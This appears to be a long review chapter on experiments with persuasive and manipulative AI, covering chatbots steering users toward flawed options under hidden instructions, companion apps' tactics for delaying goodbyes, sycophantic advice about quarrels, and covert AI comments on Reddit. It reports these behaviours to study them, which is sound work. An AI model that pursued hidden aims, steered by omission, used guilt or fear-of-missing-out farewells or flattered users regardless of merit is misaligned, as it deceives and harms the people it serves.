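In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2025), Feng, Song and colleagues put people in a group chat with five AI agents that discussed giving to Save the Children. Participants stated before and after the chat how much of their $5 payment they would donate. The software gave some participants agents that matched their ethnicity, sex, age group and line of work, and gave the others agents with different identities.

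Among the 13 people whose agents resembled them, the average donation rose from 23 cents to $1.04, and eight gave more than they had first offered. Among the 16 with dissimilar agents, it rose from 16 to 38 cents, and four gave more. People with similar agents also reported considerably more pressure. One of them wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." The survey referred to "agents", so participants could hardly have thought the others were human.

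This was a pilot with 29 participants. The researchers report a significant difference between eight of 13 and four of 16, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The study had no group without agents, so some people might have raised their offer simply because the researchers asked twice. The agents also gave reasons for donating, partly from a script, and those reasons could have persuaded people without any appearance of consensus.

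Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a subtler arrangement with 480 people in Japan. One agent argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined on the participant's side and began by raising doubts. In two of those groups, the software switched Yuu's instructions in the third round, and Yuu came to agree with the persuader. In the third group, Yuu stayed sceptical throughout.

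Participants' acceptance jumped in the same round as Yuu's. But these participants had started less receptive than people without a second agent, so part of the jump may have been recovery from the doubts Yuu had raised.

Compared with having no second agent, a sceptical Yuu significantly reduced the change in attitude, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A Yuu who was won over after a friendly chat with the participant increased it by about 0.27 points, which was not significant. Without the chat, the estimated change was slightly smaller than with no Yuu. These results are weaker support for the method than the paper's title suggests. A companion who stays unconvinced seems to hinder persuasion more than a convinced one helps it. The study also measured only what people said they would like to eat in future.

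People often have good reason to follow a consensus, but agreement among machines is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Suppose five friends each judge yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is right, and decide independently. If all five say yes, the odds that they are right go up by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. If four of them are only repeating the first, the factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If somebody has told all five to say yes whatever they think, the factor is 1, which means their agreement provides no evidence.

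In the last case, the software made Yuu agree in the third round regardless of the arguments' quality, so Yuu's change of mind was no evidence about healthy eating. The five donors were similarly uninformative because they followed one designer's script and prompts. They were also agents with no money, so the donations they announced never happened and were a poor guide to what similar people give, which is what a social norm is supposed to show.

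If models from several companies all judged a charity to be well run, their agreement would be some evidence that it was, provided they had no instructions to persuade and a real chance of disagreeing. It would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges, because the models learn from much of the same text and probably make some of the same mistakes.

The agents' arguments are a separate matter, since a reason for eating breakfast is equally good or bad whoever gives it. A fundraiser who wants honest social proof can quote real behaviour. In the experiments by Caffier and colleagues, for instance, 90% and 77% of participants, all real people, gave away at least part of their bonus in real money, though only a few cents.

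### Cheap actions and paid attention

Participants in these experiments gave up little. Signing a petition takes about a minute, and the donations came out of small bonuses they had just received, which are probably easier to give away than money already in the bank. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. The vaccine trials described earlier partly support this caution, since a single conversation briefly raised parents' intentions to vaccinate but produced no detectable increase in vaccination.

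The researchers had also paid the participants, who had to exchange at least two rounds of messages to finish the study. Someone who comes across a campaign's chatbot on a website can close the window. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that effects like those in the studies have not shown up in the wider world. The later section on field trials covers this question.

Suppose a charity invites 10,000 visitors to its website to talk about a petition, and one in a hundred stays for seven minutes. At the rate in the second experiment, those 100 conversations would produce about 20 extra signatures. The number could be higher, since the people who stay would mostly be supporters, who are the ones who sign. But a plain "sign here" button would also produce 20 signatures if one visitor in 500 used it.

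## Advisers with a hidden aim

The petition chatbots hid their purpose during the conversation, but each ended with an open request that people could refuse. People come to an adviser with a question and expect the answer to serve their interests. A chatbot that favours somebody else's interests can therefore change their decision without making a request they could refuse.

Suppose Daniel asks his bank's chatbot where to keep £5,000 of savings. It could tell him, falsely, that the bank's own account pays the best rate in the country. It could say only true things while following a hidden instruction to get him to choose that account. Or it could describe the account's advantages and leave out the withdrawal fee. False claims, concealed goals and one-sided arguments often occur together, but not always, and the experiments on advisers combine them in different ways.

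### Steering people towards a worse option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025; published in *PNAS* in September 2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult GPT-4o on hypothetical decisions. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

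Each decision had one good option and three flawed ones. The flawed purchases were a product modelled on online scams, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The flawed ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral adviser, an adviser with a hidden aim, or an adviser with the same aim and a list of known influence tactics. The chatbot's instructions expressed the hidden aim as a score, with 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular flawed option, 50 for another flawed option and none for the good one.

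| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a flawed option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional decisions: moved to a flawed option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional decisions: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The preprint's abstract gives a higher figure (35.8%) for harmful shifts in purchases with the neutral adviser, but the gap is large with either figure. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the journal version, the odds of preferring a flawed option were roughly five to eight times higher with the steering advisers.

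People with a steering adviser also missed out on the help a neutral one gave. Nearly a third of purchase decisions improved after neutral advice, compared with about one in twenty after steered advice.

Sabour and colleagues suggest that people were easier to steer on purchases because they see AI as objective about such things. The products were also invented and unnamed, so participants had little to judge them by except the descriptions and the adviser, whereas most people have some experience of falling out with a friend.

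Nobody in this experiment spent money, and the researchers had to decide which option was best. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which the choice had a clear right answer. The 3,700 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%.

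Expertise may not offer much protection against an adviser with a hidden aim. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised neurocritical care cases to 225 physicians from 42 countries, all of whom worked in that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. The instructions were either to support the options that a panel of experts had agreed were correct or to steer the physician towards those the panel had agreed were harmful. The steering instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and cut the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

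### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts. This is weak evidence that a hidden goal is enough by itself. Each group had only about 40 people making three decisions each, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Even the adviser without the list was instructed to reason before each reply about the user's beliefs and emotions, and about the vulnerabilities that went with their personality scores. It probably worked out some tactics for itself.

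The adviser with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In emotional decisions, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good, while 5.1% used guilt. The researchers found fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional decisions.

Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people is a better test of what tactics add. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model's replies contain manipulative tactics (its propensity to manipulate) from how far it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy), and they connect the two measures to different harms. A chatbot that tries to frighten Daniel into opening an account wrongs him even if he ignores it, because it tries to bypass his judgement. If he opens the account and loses money, the loss is a further harm, which a chatbot could also cause without using any tactic on the list.

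Listing manipulative tactics in the chatbot's instructions more than tripled the share of replies that contained one, as the opening section described. Whether this made the chatbot more effective depended on the subject. Participants discussed a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a steady and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. The control group read one-sided information cards.

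| Subject | What the chatbot changed more than the cards did | What the listed tactics added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strength and direction of opinions; interest in signing a petition | Nothing significant |
| Finance | Strength and direction of preferences; willingness to stake a bonus on the chosen strategy | Strengthened existing preferences more often |
| Health | Direction of preferences, but only with the listed tactics | Reversed preferences more often |

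The chatbot was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stiffer on health topics, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The finance result may partly reflect ordinary learning, since people can ask a chatbot questions about a fund, which they can't do with a card. Neither fund was the wrong choice, so a changed preference doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off.

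Individual tactics had mixed associations with success. In policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and raising doubts about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These are exploratory correlations. If the model used fear mainly when somebody was already resisting, fear would look ineffective even if it worked.

Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed significantly in only five of 14. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, although the conversations and cards less often strengthened their existing views on these subjects. On policy, Americans were more likely than the British to donate and to become firmer in their views.

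The country comparisons used overall rates for each outcome, not how much the chatbot added to the effect of the cards. Indian participants might have been more willing to agree to a researcher's request, or the bonus might have meant something different to them. Even so, a developer that tests its model on British volunteers can't assume that the results hold in India.

### Steering without lying

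An adviser can change a decision without lying. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant on hand. They instructed the assistant to ask people about their preferences and subtly steer them towards one product, but not to lie.

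The researchers varied which product the assistant was instructed to promote. In hypothetical purchases, people were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a product when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the alternative. So roughly one person in three would have chosen differently if the assistant had been told to promote the other product.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose from a catalogue of about 5,500 books, believing they would receive the one they picked. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored.

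Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% did. The results were similar for five models from different companies. Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to promote rather than from talking to a chatbot.

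The models praised nearly every sponsored book and occasionally invented something about one. But steering was most strongly associated with how they treated the other books, which they described briefly and flatly or with warnings. This is again a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. If this treatment did steer readers, a reader could check every statement and still be misled, because the chatbot said so little in favour of the alternatives. Daniel could likewise check everything he was told and still not learn about the withdrawal fee.

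Only 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept the book they had picked when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and take this as a sign that people steered by the chatbot had real conviction. But the low percentages also mean that most participants valued their book at less than a dollar, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion. Among people whose chatbot had been promoting sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

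### An honest agent with an assigned opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that experts who delegate analysis to an AI agent are usually thought to keep the important decisions for themselves. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial of this assumption using its own coding agent, Claude Code. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused an outcome. The specialists analysed data on an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend or end the programme.

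The participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. One example, in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), is whether to measure a farm's output by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

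Participants chose the agent's answer on 86% of these decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. Asking experts for their opinion before the agent gives its own would therefore protect them only partly.

The agent was also randomly assigned a final recommendation to favour, but this had no statistically significant effect. Instead, it seems to have influenced the conclusion through the choice of methods. In an exploratory analysis, the analytical choices it was assigned to favour correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

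Participants who followed the agent were not necessarily making a mistake, since both answers were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons for the one it favoured. They may also have gained from its help. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without.

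The danger is greater when many analysts use the same model. If the model favours one method, a hundred studies could reach the same conclusion without independently confirming it, much like the agents that agreed on a charity donation.

The trial was small, and Anthropic's researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. It also had no comparison group in which a human colleague argued for an assigned answer. A confident colleague might have been just as persuasive, particularly on questions where neither answer was wrong.

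### Moral judgements two weeks later

A small study from Hong Kong drew attention by reporting a persuasive effect that grew over time, whereas most persuasion wears off. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral everyday wrongs were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and another four with one that kept to neutral topics.

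The persuasive chatbot always argued against the participant's starting position. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
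| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued and stayed there. The evidence that the effect grew is much weaker. Neither further change after the first day was statistically significant. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell slightly by the follow-up. After subtracting this general drift, the effect of arguing for leniency was 0.47 points both on the first day and at the follow-up. The effect of arguing for strictness grew a little, but that figure is based on only 26 people.

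The chatbot was pushing people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme scores tend to move that way anyway, as in the smoking study, so part of the original shift could also come from this tendency. The neutral cases averaged between 5 and 6, so they would not reveal this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

An effect that held steady for two weeks would still be notable, since the shifts in political opinion in the 2025 persuasion experiments had shrunk by more than half after a month. But the participants were mostly young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong, and they rated brief descriptions of other people's conduct. The chatbot had little consistent influence on how severely they wanted to punish wrongdoers, which suggests that "moral values" is too broad a term for what changed.

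### Separating falsehood, concealment and one-sidedness

All of these advisers had a goal or an assigned opinion that the user didn't know about. None of the experiments varied both whether the adviser announced its goal and whether its arguments were balanced. The results show that such advisers can influence users without lying, but not how much of the effect comes from hiding the goal and how much from one-sided arguments.

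Comparing the effect sizes can't settle this either. The specialists followed the honest agent more often than shoppers followed a chatbot promoting sponsored books, but choosing between two sound statistical methods is very different from choosing a novel. People are probably easier to influence when they have no strong reason to prefer either option.

A bank could run the missing experiment with customers like Daniel. Every version of its chatbot would say only true things. Half the customers would learn at the start that it was promoting the bank's account. Within each half, some chatbots would mention the account's drawbacks and its rivals' merits, and others would omit them. The bank could then compare how many customers in each group opened the account.

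Daniel can defend himself better against some of these problems than others. He can catch a false interest rate by looking up the real one. An omitted fee is harder to catch because he has to suspect it exists before he can ask about it. He has no independent way to find a hidden instruction, and the chatbot may not answer truthfully if he asks. The later section on laws and safeguards considers whether warnings help.

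### Whether people notice

Researchers have measured awareness of steering in quite different ways, which accounts for some of the spread in their results.

| Study | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Unprompted comments about ulterior motives | 13% with a hidden aim, 29% with added tactics, none with neutral advice |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional decisions | Unprompted comments about ulterior motives | 8%, 10% and 3% |
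| Werner and colleagues | Answers to a question about whether the assistant tried to influence them | 61% noticed |
| Salvi and colleagues | Answers to a question about bias | 22% noticed, or 15% when the model hid its intent |
| Barrit and colleagues | Physicians' reports about the AI | 2 of 225 suspected systematic steering |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Mentions of the agent when justifying decisions | 15% mentioned it |

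Asking people directly whether they suspected anything can make them suspicious, while counting only unprompted comments misses people who noticed something and didn't mention it. A justification that leaves out the agent is even weaker evidence, because specialists asked why they chose a method normally explain its merits, not who suggested it. But 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

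Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers concluded from this that participants were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, since people can like somebody who is plainly trying to persuade them.

Noticing that an assistant is steering them does not reliably protect people. In the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, the assistant still had a significant effect on those who noticed. Some of them may have thought its reasons were good anyway.

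Hiding a chatbot's aim can make it less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting certain books, 40.7% of people chose one, down from 61.2%. The models described the books less one-sidedly, which made the promotion harder to detect but also less effective. By contrast, the extra tactics in the purchase decisions studied by Sabour and colleagues seem to have drawn more suspicion without producing more harmful choices.

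Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an adviser has a hidden aim. In the purchase decisions, 87% of people with the hidden-aim adviser called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also had the list of tactics and 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, the figure was about 87% for both the hidden-aim and neutral advisers.

High ratings don't show that an adviser influenced anybody. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared people who discussed a donation with an AI adviser, people who discussed it with another person, and people who had no discussion. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

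Most of these experiments covered a single session; a later section looks at concealed persuasion over weeks of ordinary use. A person might grow suspicious after several bad recommendations, or come to trust the adviser more and check it less. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, physicians made a series of decisions with the steering model. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model.

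## Companion apps that resist goodbyes and chatbots that flatter

The advisers in the last section tried to change a single decision. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, often depend on people staying and coming back, because some earn money from the time people spend on them. General-purpose chatbots can also keep people coming back by agreeing with them. A company can end up with either kind of influence without a hidden instruction, just by keeping whatever users respond to.

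### Six ways to delay a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which signals that they are about to leave. Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half did after long conversations.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted the replies by tactic.

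| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if nobody had said it | 3% |

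The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). These five averaged 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies.

Only the apps' side of these conversations was real, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The audit also can't show that the companies planned the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye on any app. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training or developers' prompts, or is accidental.

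### Why people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. When each participant then said goodbye, Jessie responded with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could end the conversation at any time with a visible button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

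The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which people read the same manipulative replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
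| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The study's best-known finding is that manipulative farewells increased engagement up to 14-fold. That figure counts messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and it is large because people in the neutral group sent almost none. In absolute terms, people who got the reply sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

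Some of those messages came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many were polite, including more than half of those who continued after Jessie wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" After Jessie pretended to grab one person by the arm, that person offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

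Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically explained the effect of fear of missing out. Jessie had written that there was "one more thing" to say, and people wanted to know what it was. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Reactance benefited the app here, because even angry replies counted as engagement.

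Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply raised curiosity from just over 50 to about 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at around 57 with either reply. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

The result on enjoyment matters because staying for fun would not be evidence of manipulation. But participants gave their ratings from memory after any extra chat, and they were asked whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun, not whether it was. Jessie's neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others left something to respond to. A friendly "What are you up to tonight?" might have kept people for a minute too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from the habit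 of answering.

### What the tactics cost the companies

In the separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond increased these reactions less. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic for keeping people, did not significantly increase any of them.

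The researchers did not measure trust directly. Their closest measure was how manipulative a reply seemed, which was also the most consistent predictor of the penalties. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. The experiment only partly supports this, because participants did rate the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but didn't hold it against the company. Noticing manipulation may still help. A later abstract of the study, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

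These were the stated intentions of people who had read one message from a fictional app, so the real effect on customer numbers is unknown. Companies still have a clear commercial incentive to use these tactics. A company that tests several versions of its chatbot and keeps the one with the longest sessions could adopt appeals to fear of missing out without anyone deciding to manipulate users. De Freitas told Harvard that companies should reconsider these tactics, "or at least, consider maybe only using some of them". That makes sense as business advice, but the tactics that are least risky for a company are also the ones users are least likely to punish.

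### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how common it is and tests how it affects users who ask for advice about other people.

They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. Because the models could answer only "wrong" or "not wrong", random answers would also have favoured the writer about half the time, so this figure alone doesn't separate flattery from poor judgement. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's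 signature. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) report that they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

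People who had talked to the flattering model about their own conflict rated themselves about one point further "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make repairs. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

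The experiments had no neutral group, so the flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or the criticism may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. That is reasonable, but it means the results compare two extremes and don't show how much a flattering chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

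Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it slightly more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The researchers argue that people like to think of themselves as good, so they value an adviser that confirms it. Participants also mistook agreement for impartiality. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model. But the critical model condemned participants for eight rounds, so one that disagreed tactfully might have been just as popular as the flattering model.

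People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI than when the same words were attributed to a person, but it influenced them just as much in both cases.

### How flattery works against induced hypocrisy

Suppose Owen promised to help his sister move house and went to a football match instead. He believes people should keep their promises, and he feels bad. An agent using induced hypocrisy would have him say why promises matter and then recall breaking his own, to prompt him to ring his sister.

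A flattering chatbot writes that Owen works hard and was entitled to a day off. The people in the study by Bosone and colleagues had to find their own excuses, but Owen gets his from a source he may consider objective. The excuse removes his discomfort, which was one of his reasons to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure discomfort, so this explanation is an inference. Their exploratory analysis suggests another explanation, that flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and both could be true. Owen may not ring because nobody has reminded him that his sister carried the boxes alone.

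Discomfort isn't always deserved, either. Someone who feels guilty about leaving a violent partner needs to hear that they did nothing wrong, and an agent that encouraged them to dwell on broken promises would do harm. The problem with sycophancy is that the approval doesn't depend on what the person did, so Owen would have received it whether he had missed the move for a football match or a funeral.

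### Repeated use, and users who are young or lonely

A single flattering conversation might matter little if friends later say something different. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. One study assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them over time, providing a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. According to the paper, the flattery made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If that leads people to confide in the chatbot more, they will also hear fewer objections.

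People seem to act on this sort of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who talked with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships.

Participants in the main experiments were adults averaging around 40 years old, but many companion users are much younger. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. De Freitas and colleagues say adolescents still need to be studied because they may be more susceptible to emotional pressure.

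Lonely people may be at greater risk from the same tactics. Participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, which probably explains why guilt had no measurable effect. "I need you" could affect someone differently if they have talked to the same companion every night for a year. According to Harvard, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that some attached users had mental health crises when Replika made its chatbots less romantic in 2023.

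### The companies' replies and the case for companions

None of the AI companies commented directly on the sycophancy study when it appeared in *Science*, according to the Hutch Post, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on the problem. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, OpenAI had admitted a year earlier that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it was building more safeguards. Google declined to comment.

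Developers may find flattery hard to remove because they train models partly on users' preferences. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of that training. In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of agreement depends on whether people use the AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant. They compared models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and a close friend might have been more supportive or more frank.

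Character.AI, which faced a lawsuit over a 14-year-old user's death, limited under-18s to two hours a day and moved to end their open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Many young users posted on forums about their grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens". Their grief is evidence that they depended on the conversations and valued them deeply.

In experiments before the farewell study, De Freitas's team found that AI companions made people less lonely. Nearly a third of American adults feel lonely at least once a week, according to Harvard's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), so even modest relief could help many people. De Freitas told Karpas that, in theory, companies could provide the benefits without the harms. Flourish's record in the audit shows that a companion app can accept a goodbye, but the audit did not test whether Flourish users feel less lonely than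 Replika users.

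## Covert persuasion in the field: Reddit and an eight-week trial

Nearly everyone in the chatbot experiments so far had signed up for a study and set aside time for it. Two other experiments came closer to ordinary life. In one, AI accounts argued with members of a Reddit forum who did not know about the experiment, and the lead researcher later received a formal warning. In the other, a chatbot slipped political arguments into eight weeks of everyday use, with almost no effect on people's views.

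### Four months of undisclosed comments

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Researchers at the University of Zurich broke that rule from November 2024 to March 2025. They used dozens of accounts, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Language models wrote the comments, and the researchers read each one to check for harm before posting it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

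Some comments included invented life stories. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to have survived statutory rape at 15. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators also listed accounts posing as a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

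The researchers also used one language model to guess a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier comments, and gave those guesses to the model writing the reply. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again.

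### How persuasive the comments were

The best-known claim about the results is that AI comments were six times more persuasive than human ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaigning site, repeats this figure from the news outlet Straight Arrow News. The researchers had shared only a preliminary draft, which was no longer public by 30 April 2025.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret. If human comments earned a delta 2% of the time, six times that rate would be 12%, so most AI comments would still have failed to earn one. Many people on a forum write only a line or two, which makes them easier to beat than someone who is trying hard. The moderators also objected that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work, which makes it harder to tell what produced the result.

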